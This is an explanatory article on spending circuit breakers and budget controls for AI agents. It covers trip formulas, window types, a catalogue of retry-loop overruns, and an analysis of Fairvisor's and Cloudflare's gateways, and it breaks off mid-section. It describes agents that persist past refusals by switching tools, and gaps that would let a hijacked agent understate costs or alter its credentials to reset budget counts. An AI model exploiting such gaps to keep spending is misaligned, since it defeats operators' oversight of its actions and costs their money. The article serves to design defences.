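# Circuit breakers that freeze AI agents for runaway spending

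## What a spending circuit breaker is and how it counts

A spending circuit breaker is software that sits between an AI agent and whatever the agent pays for. It tracks how fast the agent spends and how often a rule refuses the agent's attempts, and once either count reaches a threshold, it refuses all further attempts. An agent here is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as calling tools or paying, without a person approving each one. The name comes from the switch in a household fuse box that cuts the current when a wire carries too much. Agents need a similar cutoff because they can lose money faster than a person can notice and react.

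The breaker trips when the count reaches the threshold. This freezes the agent until a reset, which happens either after a fixed waiting time (the cooldown) or when a person decides on it. A false trip is one that freezes an agent doing legitimate work. Microsoft, which describes a cost-control system for agents named TokenOps, treats a halt as the last resort because stopping a healthy run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid.

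### How an agent spends

An agent spends money whenever it runs. The company that hosts the model bills for both input and output by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Nobody knows the exact price of a call until it ends, because the model's output can vary in length. Tools may also charge for each request, often in tiny amounts. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, supports payments as small as $0.000001 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests.

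Some agents also have their own payment cards or wallets. The start-up AgentPay issues cards to agents, and its *Policy cookbook* includes a spending limit for each card. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes an agent wallet that limits how much value can leave in any 24 hours and requires a second confirmation from the owner to exceed that limit. When an agent requests a payment, the wallet software checks the request against such rules. Software from Cobo, another wallet provider, can allow the request, hold it for the owner's approval, or reject it with an error code and a reason.

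A blocked attempt is a request that a rule refuses before it takes effect. An ordinary program might stop there, but an agent reads the refusal and chooses its next step. In *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, Ugbomeh (2026) identifies this persistence as the danger, because agents change tools, scope and arguments until something works. Often the agent changes nothing relevant and repeats a failed action in a form that cannot succeed, which is called a retry loop. A retry loop can also start from an action that only seemed to fail. For example, if a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, every repetition costs money.

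### Why a budget cap does not stop a burst

A budget cap limits total spending over a period, however fast the money is spent. Such caps are common. Mistral's *Usage limits*, for example, describes a monthly cap that customers can set. Once spending reaches the cap, the company rejects further requests until the next billing period or until the customer raises the limit. But a cap doesn't stop rapid spending below the limit. Suppose an operator caps an agent at $100 a day, and the agent falls into a loop and makes 90 purchases of $1 each in two minutes. The operator has lost $90, and the agent can still spend another $10.

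Unlike a circuit breaker, a rate limit refuses only the excess requests in a given stretch of time and leaves the agent running. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes the usual form of refusal, an error message with the time to wait before trying again. The looping agent makes 45 purchases a minute, so a limit of 60 a minute would refuse none of them. A limit of 30 would refuse a third, and the loop would continue, with the operator having spent $60 after two minutes instead of $90.

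A circuit breaker set to trip at $10 within 60 seconds would end the episode after about 13 seconds, when spending reached $10. *Spend Velocity*, a manual page for the Python agent-budget library Shekel, gives a similar example. A $50 cap would not stop an agent from spending $40 in two minutes, but a velocity limit of $1 a minute would stop it after the first dollar.

The cap is still needed alongside the breaker. In another of Shekel's cases, an agent that runs for eight hours and slowly accumulates $48 may never spend fast enough to trip the breaker. Fairvisor's *Circuit Breaker* also uses separate controls for the period's total and for a sudden spike.

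### The two trip conditions

Velocity is spending, or the number of attempts, per unit of time. To measure it a monitor needs a window, the stretch of time over which it counts. Let *W* be the length of the window in seconds and *S* a sum of money. If the agent makes payments *a*₁, *a*₂, … at times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, then its spending in the window that ends at time *t* is

V(t) = the sum of all aᵢ with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t,

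and the breaker trips when **V(t) ≥ S**. In the example *W* is 60 and *S* is $10. Put 1 in place of every amount and the same formula counts attempts. *brakes* (2026), a safety package for agents in the programming language Go, has a breaker of this second type.

The other condition is a blocked burst, meaning many refusals in a row or within a short window. The breaker trips when **r ≥ K**, where *r* is the number of refusals since the last action that went through. Alternatively, it trips when **R(t) ≥ K**, where R(t) is the number of all refusals in that window.

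These two ways of counting refusals can give different results. Suppose *K* = 3 and an agent's attempts repeat the pattern refused, refused, allowed. The count of consecutive refusals never exceeds two, although two thirds of the attempts fail, while a count over the last six attempts reaches four and trips the breaker. Counting consecutive refusals can also be harsh, because old failures don't expire with time. In AgentValet, an access-control service for agents, two failures stay on the record indefinitely, and a third trips the breaker unless a success has come in between.

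The velocity condition stops spending that the rules would have allowed. Each of the 90 purchases was within the limits, and only their total over a short time looked wrong. A retry loop produces this pattern, and so does a denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the victim's metered bill. Legitimate work can produce it too, for example when an agent buys a batch of tickets as soon as a sale opens.

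A burst of blocked payments can justify freezing an agent even though no money has left the wallet. The documentation of Kova Wallet, a wallet for agents, gives three reasons: repeated denials use up computing resources, fill the audit log with noise, and may mean that somebody has taken over the agent. An agent that asks its model what to do after each refusal also pays for those calls. But refusals are mainly useful as evidence. An agent that keeps trying to pay an address outside its approved list may be broken or hijacked, and the rules might permit its next attempt. This evidence is far from conclusive, because a healthy agent will also collect refusals if its owner forgot to add a new supplier to the list.

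Vendors sometimes use "velocity" more broadly. PolicyLayer's *What is Spending Velocity?*, a glossary entry from a company that sells controls for agents, also includes changes from an agent's usual behavior. If an agent that normally makes five payments an hour suddenly makes fifty, that is suspicious even if fifty is below the limit. In the formula, *S* then becomes a multiple of the agent's normal spending. This catches smaller jumps, but it requires a record of normal spending, which a new agent doesn't have.

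The timing of the monitor's count also matters. *brakes* counts actions before they run, so it can refuse the action that would cross the threshold. An action's cost is known only after it runs, so the spending breaker can stop only the action after the one that went over. Parallel calls increase the overspend. Cloudflare, whose gateway enforces spending limits on model calls, warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed a limit because the gateway records each cost after completion. Suppose the threshold is $10, the counter is at $9, and the agent launches 50 calls at once, each costing 40 cents. All 50 pass and the bill reaches $29, so the most an agent can lose is higher than *S*, the level at which the breaker trips.

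### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window resets to zero at set times, such as the start of every minute. A sliding window always covers the last *W* seconds. Ripple, which offers wallets to businesses, explains that with a sliding window for payments, older transactions dropping out frees up room for new ones.

Fixed windows can miss a burst that straddles a boundary. Suppose the threshold is again $10 a minute, and an agent spends $9 between 12:00:50 and 12:00:59, then another $9 between 12:01:01 and 12:01:10. Each minute contains only $9, so a breaker with fixed windows doesn't trip, even though the agent spends $18 in 20 seconds. In general, an agent can spend almost 2*S* in much less time than *W* without tripping it. A sliding window would have tripped at the first dollar after 12:01, when spending reached $10.

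A sliding window requires the monitor to store the time and amount of every recent payment, so most systems approximate it. Resilience4j's *Comparison to Netflix Hystrix* explains that Hystrix, a breaker library from Netflix, keeps ten one-second buckets and discards the oldest when a new second begins. Other systems estimate the sliding total from two neighbouring fixed windows. In the design described in that comparison, Resilience4j, a rival library, stored the results of a fixed number of recent calls, regardless of when they happened, which works equally well for busy and quiet systems. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes another method, the token bucket (these "tokens" are permits, not text), in which an allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, so there is no boundary between windows that a burst could straddle.

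The length of the window matters as much as its type. Limits of $10 in 60 seconds and $600 in an hour allow the same average rate of spending, but the hourly limit lets an agent spend $599 in the first minute. With the 60-second limit, a single legitimate purchase of $12 trips the breaker.

### Closed, open and half-open

The names of a breaker's states come from electrical engineering and confuse most people at first. A *closed* breaker is one through which current flows: the agent's actions pass and the monitor counts. An *open* breaker has interrupted the circuit, and every action meets a refusal. (Usage slips even among vendors. PolicyLayer's *What is a Circuit Breaker for AI Agents?* has the breaker "reopen" after a cooldown, where an engineer would have it close.)

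Many breakers have a third state, *half-open*, in which they let a trial action through after the cooldown ends. If the action succeeds, the breaker closes; if it fails, the breaker reopens and a new cooldown begins. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that closes only after several successes in a row but reopens after a single failure. For agents, the trial is a test payment, as in PolicyLayer's *What is an x402 Circuit Breaker?*.

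A test payment may not reveal much. After a velocity trip, it will most likely succeed whether or not the agent has left its loop, because the agent's payments were succeeding all along. After a blocked burst, the test is a little more informative, since an agent that still tries to pay a forbidden address will fail it. The test also costs money, and the payer cannot charge back a blockchain payment. *brakes* and Microsoft's TokenOps therefore leave the reset to an operator. But by default, *brakes* keeps the freeze in the computer's memory, so restarting the program ends it even if no one has looked into the cause.

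### Where the pattern comes from, and what changed

Software engineers used circuit breakers long before they had AI agents. They usually credit the pattern to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, which Toolshed Technologies (2007) described as new in May 2007. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, says Nygard popularised the pattern, and Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, is not sure he invented it.

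Programmers used to wrap every call to a remote server in a retry loop, code that tried again after a failure. *Failure Comes in Flavors*, the slides of a talk by Nygard, objects to this because faults cluster. A fault on a remote machine tends to last for minutes or even hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail too. If the machine is merely overloaded, retries add to its load at the worst time. Nygard's breaker counts failures, stops passing calls through after too many, and tries again after a "cooling off" period.

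Netflix turned the idea into a widely used library, Hystrix, which InfoQ (2012) presented in December 2012. Under the defaults listed in Apache Camel's *Hystrix Configuration EIP*, Hystrix opens if at least 20 requests arrived in the last 10 seconds and at least 50% of them failed, and it tries again after 5 seconds. Without the minimum of 20, one failed request on a quiet night would count as an error rate of 100% and trip the breaker. Netflix has since stopped developing the library. According to the notice on its *Hystrix* page, the company's interest has moved from preset limits to ones that adapt to measured performance.

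In these cases the caller works properly and the service it calls is failing. The open circuit spares the caller a pointless wait and, according to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, gives failing services "time to recover". A spending breaker instead protects whoever pays the caller's bills, because the caller is at fault while the shop or model provider works normally and accepts every payment.

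Much of the older design no longer makes sense after this reversal. In Fowler's sample code, a successful call resets the failure count to zero, which is sensible if success means that the server has recovered. But all 90 purchases in the example succeeded, so Hystrix would have measured an error rate of zero and never tripped. An automatic retry after 5 seconds is just as hard to justify, because waiting does not get an agent out of a loop. A spending breaker must also sit where the caller cannot reach it, rather than in the caller's own code, where programmers put the older kind. Ugbomeh requires this separation, and *brakes* gives the agent no action that could switch the breaker off.

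An old objection to circuit breakers still applies. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that large systems normally fail in part, and that a breaker turns a partial failure into a complete one. He gives the example of a database split by the first letter of the user's name. If the section for A to H is overloaded and the breaker trips, users called Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them. Similarly, if a company runs 20 agents from one wallet and counts their spending together, one agent stuck in a loop freezes all 20. Counting each agent's spending separately would avoid that, but each agent could then spend just under $10 a minute without tripping a breaker, and the wallet could lose almost $200 a minute.

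## Retry loops on record: a catalogue of 63 budget overruns

Agents have fallen into loops like this many times, though nobody knows how often. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), by an independent researcher, is one of the few systematic records. It lists 63 confirmed incidents of overspending between 2023 and April 2026, across 21 frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build and run agents.

### How Khan collected the cases

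Khan searched GitHub for agent projects that at least 1,000 users had bookmarked and that either offered a budget setting or had a bug report with runaway cost in its title. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates, and kept 110. Each had to state a loss in dollars or tokens, describe how the failure happened, or contain an admission from the project's maintainers. The 110 consist of the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken spending control, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases.

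A second rater then classified the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The four classes were faults since fixed, faults not yet fixed, maintainers' admissions and feature requests. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. The class sizes put *c* at about 0.35, and κ comes to 0.837. Perfect agreement would give 1, and guessing would give 0.

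This result supports the four classes but not the count of 63. The two fault classes together contain 82 reports, and Khan arrived at 63 through a separate editorial grouping that the published labels don't reproduce.

Agreement about causes was much weaker. Khan sorts the 110 reports into eight mechanisms, and retry loops are the largest group, with 27 reports (about a quarter) from 12 frameworks. A second rater's sorting matched Khan's only at κ = 0.44, though Khan writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody checked the mechanisms a second time. Many reports fit more than one group. In one, the software ignored a user's setting to turn off retries after timeouts, so the report fits both retry loops and lost settings. Another rater might well arrive at a different share for retry loops.

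An operator can't estimate the risk of an overrun from these numbers, because Khan chose projects partly for their users' complaints about costs and there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble. As a check, Khan also selected 20 projects by popularity alone and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. That suggests the problem isn't limited to the hand-picked projects, but only one person coded this second sample, and it also lacks a count of agents that ran without trouble.

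Khan also found no case in which a safeguard prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people rarely file fault reports about overruns that were prevented.

### Four loops, step by step

One of the catalogue's loops occurred in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent replaces a conversation that gets too long with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, a huge file or tool output can fill the freed space immediately, so the agent compacts again, and every round costs money. In Khan's case, a compaction loop cost one user $235 in four days, and a patch followed two days after the report. Claude Code now gives up after several fruitless compactions in a row, a small circuit breaker for this one kind of loop. The spending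 breaker from the earlier example, which trips at $10 in 60 seconds, might have missed the loop, since $235 in four days averages 4 cents a minute.

Khan's catalogue leaves out closed commercial products such as Cursor and Replit's agent, but their users describe similar failures in forums and blogs. The details are less certain because they are self-reported. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user of OpenAI's programming agent reports that the agent announced a change, compacted the conversation, and then announced the change again. Sometimes it redid work it had already finished. When the user checked in the morning, about nine hours later, the agent had used the whole week's allowance and still hadn't finished the task.

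A retry loop can start without any mistake by the model. Pouria Mojabi ran an agent through a gateway, software that passes requests on to various models. The gateway found that the configured model differed from the one the session had last used, raised an error, and tried again with another model. It had no retry limit and repeated this every 25 to 90 seconds for 20 minutes, sending the full prompt of more than 60,000 tokens each time. About 20 attempts add up to at least 1.2 million tokens, which used up Mojabi's daily budget without producing any output.

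The fourth loop ran up a bill with an outside company. In *Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges*, a Replit user describes building a small app as a learning project. The agent recommended an outside data service, then suggested switching from its test version to the production version, which charged for requests. The agent got into a loop of errors and sent a large number of requests. Most of them failed, but the service still charged about $2,000. A breaker that counted only model tokens would have missed nearly all of that charge.

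People usually discover such spending late and by accident. The user behind *Function Call Loop burned through my budget* stopped a loop by finding and deleting the conversation running it, and added a call counter only afterwards. Spending can also go unnoticed when no loop is reported. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) that he was out to dinner when he glanced at his phone and saw that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost $1,000. Prepaid credit would normally have limited the spending, but his renewed automatically, charging his card $1,000 at a time.

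### How a loop starts and grows

Many loops begin with a timeout. An agent sends an order, and the shop accepts it and charges the card, but the reply takes 40 seconds and the agent's software waits only 30. The software reports a failure, so the agent orders again. If the shop is always this slow, it charges the card for every attempt while the software keeps reporting failures, and the loop continues until something outside the exchange stops it.

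Other loops begin when the model responds wrongly to an error message. It can fix an "Invalid date" error by correcting the date, but it should usually stop after "Access denied". Instead, it may reword the request and try again, and the new wording makes the attempt look like progress.

The attempts also get more expensive. The software normally sends the whole conversation to the model each time, including the record of earlier failures. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each failure adds *d*, then *n* attempts use

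nP + d · n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more for each failure, 20 attempts use 390,000 tokens, nearly twice what 20 attempts with the original prompt would use. Pan (2026), in *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents*, argues that people underestimate this effect. If 20% of an agent's steps fail and the agent repeats them until they succeed, it makes only 25% more calls, but Pan estimates that the token bill doubles.

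Retries can also multiply across layers. Suppose a network library tries each request three times before reporting an error, the tool that uses the library also tries three times, and the agent calls the tool three times. The server then receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, while the agent's record contains three failures. If each request costs $1.58, the bill is $42.66. A breaker that counts the agent's tool calls would count three, and a breaker next to the server would count 27, so the same threshold would allow nine times as many requests at the first breaker as at the second.

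Khan ran into this problem during an experiment with CrewAI, a widely used framework. The model kept producing badly formatted tool calls, and CrewAI retried them internally. In all ten runs, the retries ran out before CrewAI's limit on agent steps could take effect.

### Several agents with one budget

A loop gets worse when an agent hands parts of a job to sub-agents that run at the same time and share a budget. The group can overspend even if each sub-agent checks the budget before making a call. Khan showed this with three sub-agents that shared a budget of $0.00060 and each made one model call costing $0.00023. The program, like Cloudflare's gateway, recorded each cost only after the call, so all three saw that none of the budget had been spent, and together they spent $0.00069. This happened in all 30 runs.

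In another version, each sub-agent had to lock the budget, reserve the estimated cost of its call ($0.00031), and unlock the budget before calling. After one reservation only $0.00029 remained, so the program refused the other two sub-agents. None of the 30 runs went over budget. But two calls would have cost $0.00046, which was within the budget, so the high estimate blocked one affordable call in every run.

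The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so they amount to one demonstration repeated 30 times. We can't infer from them how often real systems overspend this way. Khan's own solution is a budget written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program if two sub-agents hold the same budget. This kept spending within the limit just as well as the lock did, with the advantage that a programmer can't forget it.

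Khan also tried common safeguards on a retry loop from the catalogue, with a budget of two cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen each limited the number of steps or turns, and each went over budget in all 30 runs, since a step can cost any amount. Two tools that counted dollars also went over every time, because they checked the total only after each call. In a separate test with a budget of about half a cent, CrewAI's step limit let spending reach almost 14 times the budget. Khan's version stayed within budget, but with one model it did so by refusing the first call and doing no work.

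These dollar counters all depend on the model provider to report usage correctly, and some reports are wrong. Khan simulated a provider that reported only a fifth of the true cost. All 1,000 sessions went over budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the counter with the real bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%.

### The "$1.6 million weekend"

The most dramatic retry loop in circulation probably never happened. SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* describes a company whose software reviews contracts at a cost of $1.58 each. On a Friday evening, an agent using the service hits a timeout and starts retrying. By Monday morning, it has processed the same contract a thousand times. For a batch of a thousand contracts, the bill is $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000 = $1.58 million.

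SD Times names no company, date or source and uses the story to introduce an argument for smarter gateways, so it reads as an illustration. Others have since retold it as fact. daily.dev's *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, a summary of the article, attributes the whole bill to one document processed a thousand times, though that would have cost only $1,580. Fuze's *The $1.6M Weekend* (2026) presents a similar story as a lesson the company learned "the hard way", also with a contract-review agent and a retry loop that ran from Friday to Monday. Its 4,847 calls at $330 each also come to $1.6 million. Fuze may be describing a separate incident, but the resemblance makes a retelling more likely.

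The arithmetic is useful even if the event is fictional. A thousand attempts per contract over the 60 hours from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 6 a.m. is one every 3.6 minutes, or 44 cents a minute for each contract. If a separate agent handled each contract and had its own breaker set to $10 in 60 seconds, no breaker would trip. Together, the thousand agents would spend $439 a minute and trip a shared breaker with the same threshold in under two seconds. But that shared breaker would also stop legitimate work, because reviewing ten different contracts a minute costs $15.80.

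SD Times makes the same point about rate limits: "A token rate limit measures throughput, not waste". A slow loop stays under the limit for hours. The article suggests tracking the whole session instead. Its example is an agent that has sent 127 identical requests and spent $200 at $3.21 a minute. That rate of spending is unremarkable, but there is rarely a good reason to send the same request 127 times. A simple count of duplicates would still miss an agent that rewords each request.

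Slow loops also happen in practice. *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* reports that a developer told an agent to check for new code submissions every 30 minutes and left it unattended. The agent ran 46 times in 26 hours and, together with a second forgotten session, cost about $6,000. Nothing had failed and the agent was doing what the developer had asked, so counting errors or refusals would not have helped. A daily spending cap would have helped if it acted quickly enough. Microsoft warns that a monthly cap can act only after the expensive run is over, once the month's spending has been added up.

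### What programmers can fix at the source

Programmers can prevent many of these loops in the retry code. The oldest remedy is backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, typically one second, then two, then four. With the wait doubling each time, ten retries take about 17 minutes. Many programs also add a random delay so that clients don't all retry a struggling server at once.

But backoff alone usually doesn't end a loop. If the wait stops growing at one minute, the software can still make about 3,600 attempts in a 60-hour weekend, more than three times as many as in the SD Times story. Backoff also makes a velocity breaker less useful, because it spreads the same waste over a longer time.

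A limit on retries ends the loop, as long as it covers every layer. If only one layer retries and the others pass the error up, the 27 requests in the earlier example become three. A retry budget, the remedy in Pan's title, is a shared allowance for a whole run, so an agent can't get three more attempts by switching tools. The software also needs a sensible way to respond when it reaches the limit. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's agent toolkit on what happens when a run reaches the toolkit's turn limit: "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

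Idempotency keys are for purchases that succeed even though the request times out. The buyer's software gives each intended purchase a unique identifier and sends it with every attempt. When the shop receives an identifier it has already processed, it returns the original result instead of charging again. In the SD Times story, one key per contract could have reduced the bill to $1,580 if the first review of each contract had succeeded.

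This works only if the shop supports such keys and the software uses the same key for every attempt at a purchase. If the agent no longer has a record of ordering a part, or concludes that the first order was lost, it may start a new purchase with a new key, which the shop cannot distinguish from an order by a customer who wants two.

That leaves the breaker to catch loops in which every action looks new and valid. The cause may be an agent that loses track of its earlier actions, a bug in the retry code, or an attacker who provokes the spending. The agent that made 90 purchases in two minutes could have used a different key for each one without causing an error.

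## A gateway that stops traffic when spending per minute jumps

Fairvisor is an open-source program that checks web requests before they reach a paid service. Its breaker can catch some of these loops by measuring how fast the requests spend money. An operator can run Fairvisor as the gateway or have an existing gateway check every request with it.

### The formula

The breaker in Fairvisor's *Circuit Breaker* needs only two numbers, the spending in the previous clock minute and the spending so far in the current one. If *w* is the share of the current minute that has passed, then

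rate = previous minute × (1 − w) + current minute,

and the breaker trips when the rate reaches the operator's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 500, an agent spent 480 in the previous minute, and it has spent another 200 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Then *w* is 0.25, the rate is 480 × 0.75 + 200 = 560, and the breaker trips. A fixed window would have shown only 200.

The formula assumes that the agent spread its spending evenly over the previous minute. If it spent all 480 in the first 15 seconds of that minute, its true total for the last 60 seconds is 200, so the trip is false. If it spent the 480 later in the minute, the true total is 680. The breaker can also fail to catch overspending. An agent that spends 499 in the last second of one minute can continue at just under 500 a minute without tripping it, spending almost 1,000 in about 60 seconds. Fixed windows would allow the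 same amount in two seconds.

Cloudflare has used this formula to limit requests. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* reports that the formula wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of 400 million requests, or about 12,000. The estimated rate differed from the true one by 6% on average. That is a good result for counting requests, each of which adds one to the total. The error could be much larger for an agent's spending, since one model call can cost a thousand times as much as another.

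The threshold of 500 has no currency. The breaker takes each request's cost from the first rule in the operator's policy, and under the defaults in Fairvisor's *Cost-Based Budget* every request costs 1. With this setting unchanged, the breaker trips at 500 requests a minute, whatever they actually cost. The sender can instead declare a cost with each request, but if the figure is missing or invalid, Fairvisor uses a default of 1. A $40 request with no declared cost would then count the same as a free one. Fairvisor recommends declared costs only once senders can supply trustworthy figures. That rules out letting the agent declare its own costs, because a hijacked agent could understate them.

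The breaker also checks the rate before it adds the new request's cost. If the rate is 499, a request that costs 300 goes through and brings the total to 799, and the breaker trips on the next request.

### The order of checks

The breaker is one of several checks that Fairvisor's *Request Lifecycle* describes. Fairvisor first checks the kill switches, which let an operator block a particular customer or agent by hand. It then looks for policies that cover the requested address, and allows the request if there are none. Under each policy that applies, it runs loop detection, then the breaker, then the ordinary limits such as a daily budget. An open breaker refuses requests before the budget check, so they don't use up the budget.

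Loop detection counts identical requests. In the sample settings in Fairvisor's *Loop Detection*, five identical requests within 60 seconds trigger a refusal. Requests count as identical only if their entire content matches. An agent that sends its model the whole conversation, including the latest failure, produces a different request every time, so the check misses the loop. It works better against a network library that resends the same request. It can also stop legitimate work. Each identical request restarts the 60-second clock, so an agent that checks on a job every 30 seconds would be refused after about two minutes.

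The breaker counts spending separately for each value of the first identifier in the policy's first rule. This identifier can be a company's ID, so that all the company's agents share a count, or an agent's own ID. Fairvisor can read the identifier from the credentials attached to a request, but it doesn't verify the credentials' signature. Unless another component does, an agent that can alter its credentials can start a new count.

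Each running copy of Fairvisor keeps its counts in its own memory, so it can make decisions quickly without querying a database. But if an operator spreads traffic evenly over four copies, each counts only a quarter of the spending, and a loop can spend almost 2,000 a minute without tripping a threshold of 500. Microsoft made a similar mistake while testing TokenOps. Two agents in separate processes each kept their own count, so a $2 limit for the whole run allowed $4. Microsoft fixed this with a shared record of spending, but this either adds a network round trip before each call or makes the count lag slightly.

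If Fairvisor fails to write to its counters, it allows the request. This is reasonable for a website that would rather serve a few extra requests than go offline, but a fault in the counters can switch off the spending protection. According to Fairvisor's *Enforcement at microsecond speed*, operators can choose to block requests for individual addresses when policy data is missing or out of date.

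### What the automatic reset lets through

By default, the breaker stays open until a person resets it by publishing a new version of the policy. So anyone who can change the policy can restart the agent, and a routine policy update during a freeze would probably restart it too. Both sample configurations instead turn on an automatic reset, one after 5 minutes and the other after 10. After that, the agent can spend at full speed again, because the breaker has no half-open state that lets a trial request through first.

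Take a loop that spends 2,000 a minute, with a threshold of 500 and a reset after 5 minutes. The loop reaches 500 in 15 seconds, waits out the freeze, and starts again. Each cycle lasts 5.25 minutes and costs 500, which comes to about 5,700 an hour. Without the breaker it would be 120,000. In general, a loop that spends *v* a minute, with *v* at or above the threshold *S*, costs about

60 · S / (S/v + c)

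an hour, where *c* is the cooldown in minutes. However fast the loop, this can't exceed 60 · *S*/*c*, here 6,000 an hour, apart from the small excess caused by the last request before each trip.

Slower loops can cost more:

| Loop's spending per minute | Cost per hour without the breaker | Cost per hour with the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 9,480 | 9,480 |
| 499 | 29,940 | 29,940 |
| 2,000 | 120,000 | about 5,700 |
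| 10,000 | 600,000 | about 5,900 |

The loop just below the threshold is the most expensive in the table because nothing stops it. It costs five times as much as a loop that runs twenty times faster.

With the automatic reset off, the loop at 2,000 a minute would cost about 500 in total, but a false trip on a Friday evening can stop legitimate work until Monday. An operator who prefers the automatic reset needs to hear about the trips, since this loop would cause about 274 of them a day. Alerts are off by default and go to Fairvisor's optional hosted service when turned on. Without that service, an operator can still watch the program's counter of trips.

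### Slow loops

If one unit is a cent, the threshold is $5 and the first row of the table corresponds to a loop that spends $1.58 a minute. An agent that repeated one of SD Times' $1.58 contract reviews every minute would never trip the breaker, and it would spend $5,688 in the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. A daily budget of $100 would stop it after 63 minutes each day.

A real loop may have been just as slow. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user of Google's AI Studio reports a loop that processed more than 26 million input tokens over 92 hours, an average of about 4,700 a minute. Fairvisor's documentation suggests a threshold of 10,000 tokens a minute for runaway agents, which would have missed this loop unless the tokens came in bursts. The user had also set a spending cap, but says it lagged by four days. This is one person's unverified account,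 and the disputed charge was small, with about €18 outstanding after a partial refund. Still, a loop could get past both controls this way if it stays below the velocity threshold and the cap relies on late billing data.

### One long call

The threshold of 10,000 tokens a minute is too high to catch that loop, yet many healthy agents would exceed it. An agent that reads a long document or carries a long conversation can do so with a single call. Fairvisor would let that call through, since it doesn't count a request's own tokens when deciding whether to allow it. It would then refuse the agent's next call and freeze the agent for 10 minutes, too late to save any money on the long call. One entry in Khan's catalogue records a single call of up to 2 million tokens, 200 times the threshold, which this breaker would have let through.

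Fairvisor's separate token limit can refuse such a call because it reserves an estimated number of tokens before each request. It returns any unused tokens afterward.

The low threshold helps against loops with large prompts. Mojabi's gateway resent more than 60,000 tokens every 25 to 90 seconds, and a breaker set to 10,000 would probably have let through only two or three of the 20 attempts. But a breaker that measures only token counts can't distinguish Mojabi's loop from an agent working through a long report at the second call.

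How often the breaker stops legitimate work is unknown. Its documentation describes only the design, and the benchmarks Fairvisor published in March 2026 measure only speed. The program took a median of 112 microseconds per decision and handled up to 110,500 requests a second with a simple rule. Fairvisor's *How It Works* describes a shadow mode, in which the program logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through. Operators could test a new threshold in this mode for a few weeks to see how often it would stop healthy agents. To choose a threshold, they would also need to estimate how much harm comes from stopping a healthy agent and from missing a runaway one.

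### "Retry-After: 1"

When the breaker refuses a request, the reply includes the line "Retry-After: 1", which tells the client to try again in one second. A client that follows this instruction and never gives up makes about 300 blocked attempts during a 5-minute freeze and about 600 during a 10-minute freeze. The exact number varies because, as Fairvisor's *Response Headers* explains, the program adjusts the waiting time slightly for each client. Operators can't change it.

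Fairvisor's other checks give more useful waiting times. A refusal from the daily budget gives the time left until the next day begins, loop detection gives the length of its window, and a kill switch gives one hour. The breaker could do the same, since it stores the time it tripped and has access to the cooldown length.

The blocked attempts don't prolong the freeze or reach the paid service, but they have the usual drawbacks of a blocked burst and could trip a second monitor that counts refusals.

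Fairvisor's documentation is inconsistent about whether the reply to a refused request includes the reason. The page on the breaker shows a line that names the open breaker, while the reference page on replies limits such details to debugging sessions. Without the reason, the agent receives only the web's standard "Too Many Requests" error. An ordinary rate limit returns the same error, and retrying after a second is often the right response to that.

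### Cloudflare counts later, over longer periods

Cloudflare introduced spending limits for its AI gateway in an open beta in June 2026. The limits apply to total spending over a day, a week or a month (Cloudflare, 2026), so they don't respond to a jump in spending per minute. If the window is a calendar day, an agent stuck in a loop that reaches the limit at 11:50 p.m. can start spending again ten minutes later.

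The two products also count spending differently. Fairvisor can use a cost declared in advance, which may be wrong. According to *Spend limits*, Cloudflare's gateway calculates the cost from the tokens a request used and the model's price. This estimate is more reliable, but the gateway records it only after the request has finished. If an agent starts two calls a second, each lasting 30 seconds and costing 40 cents, about 60 calls are unfinished at any moment, so the gateway's total is about $24 too low. Fairvisor largely avoids this gap if it adds the declared cost as soon as it lets a request through, as its description suggests.

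Cloudflare can give each agent its own budget, based on a label that the operator's application attaches to each request. The gateway doesn't verify the label, so an agent that can change it can get another budget. A closed beta ties budgets to verified identities instead. Operators can also set the gateway to switch to a cheaper model when a budget runs out. This keeps legitimate work going, but it also lets a runaway loop continue at a lower price.

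Combining a daily limit with a velocity breaker gives the operator more time to react. The earlier loop uses 2,000 units a minute, or $20 if a unit is a cent. A daily limit of $100 alone stops it after 5 minutes. Fairvisor's breaker alone stops it after every $5, but if the breaker resets 5 minutes after each trip, the loop can still spend about $1,370 in a day. With both, the loop takes about 100 minutes to spend $100 if nobody intervenes, which gives the operator about an hour and a half more to respond to the first trip.

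## Wallets that lock after repeated refusals

Fairvisor's breaker responds to spending. Kova, AgentValet and PolicyLayer count refusals instead, so they can freeze an agent before it has spent anything. They trip after three to ten refusals in a row, depending on the company, and the companies differ on what counts as a refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

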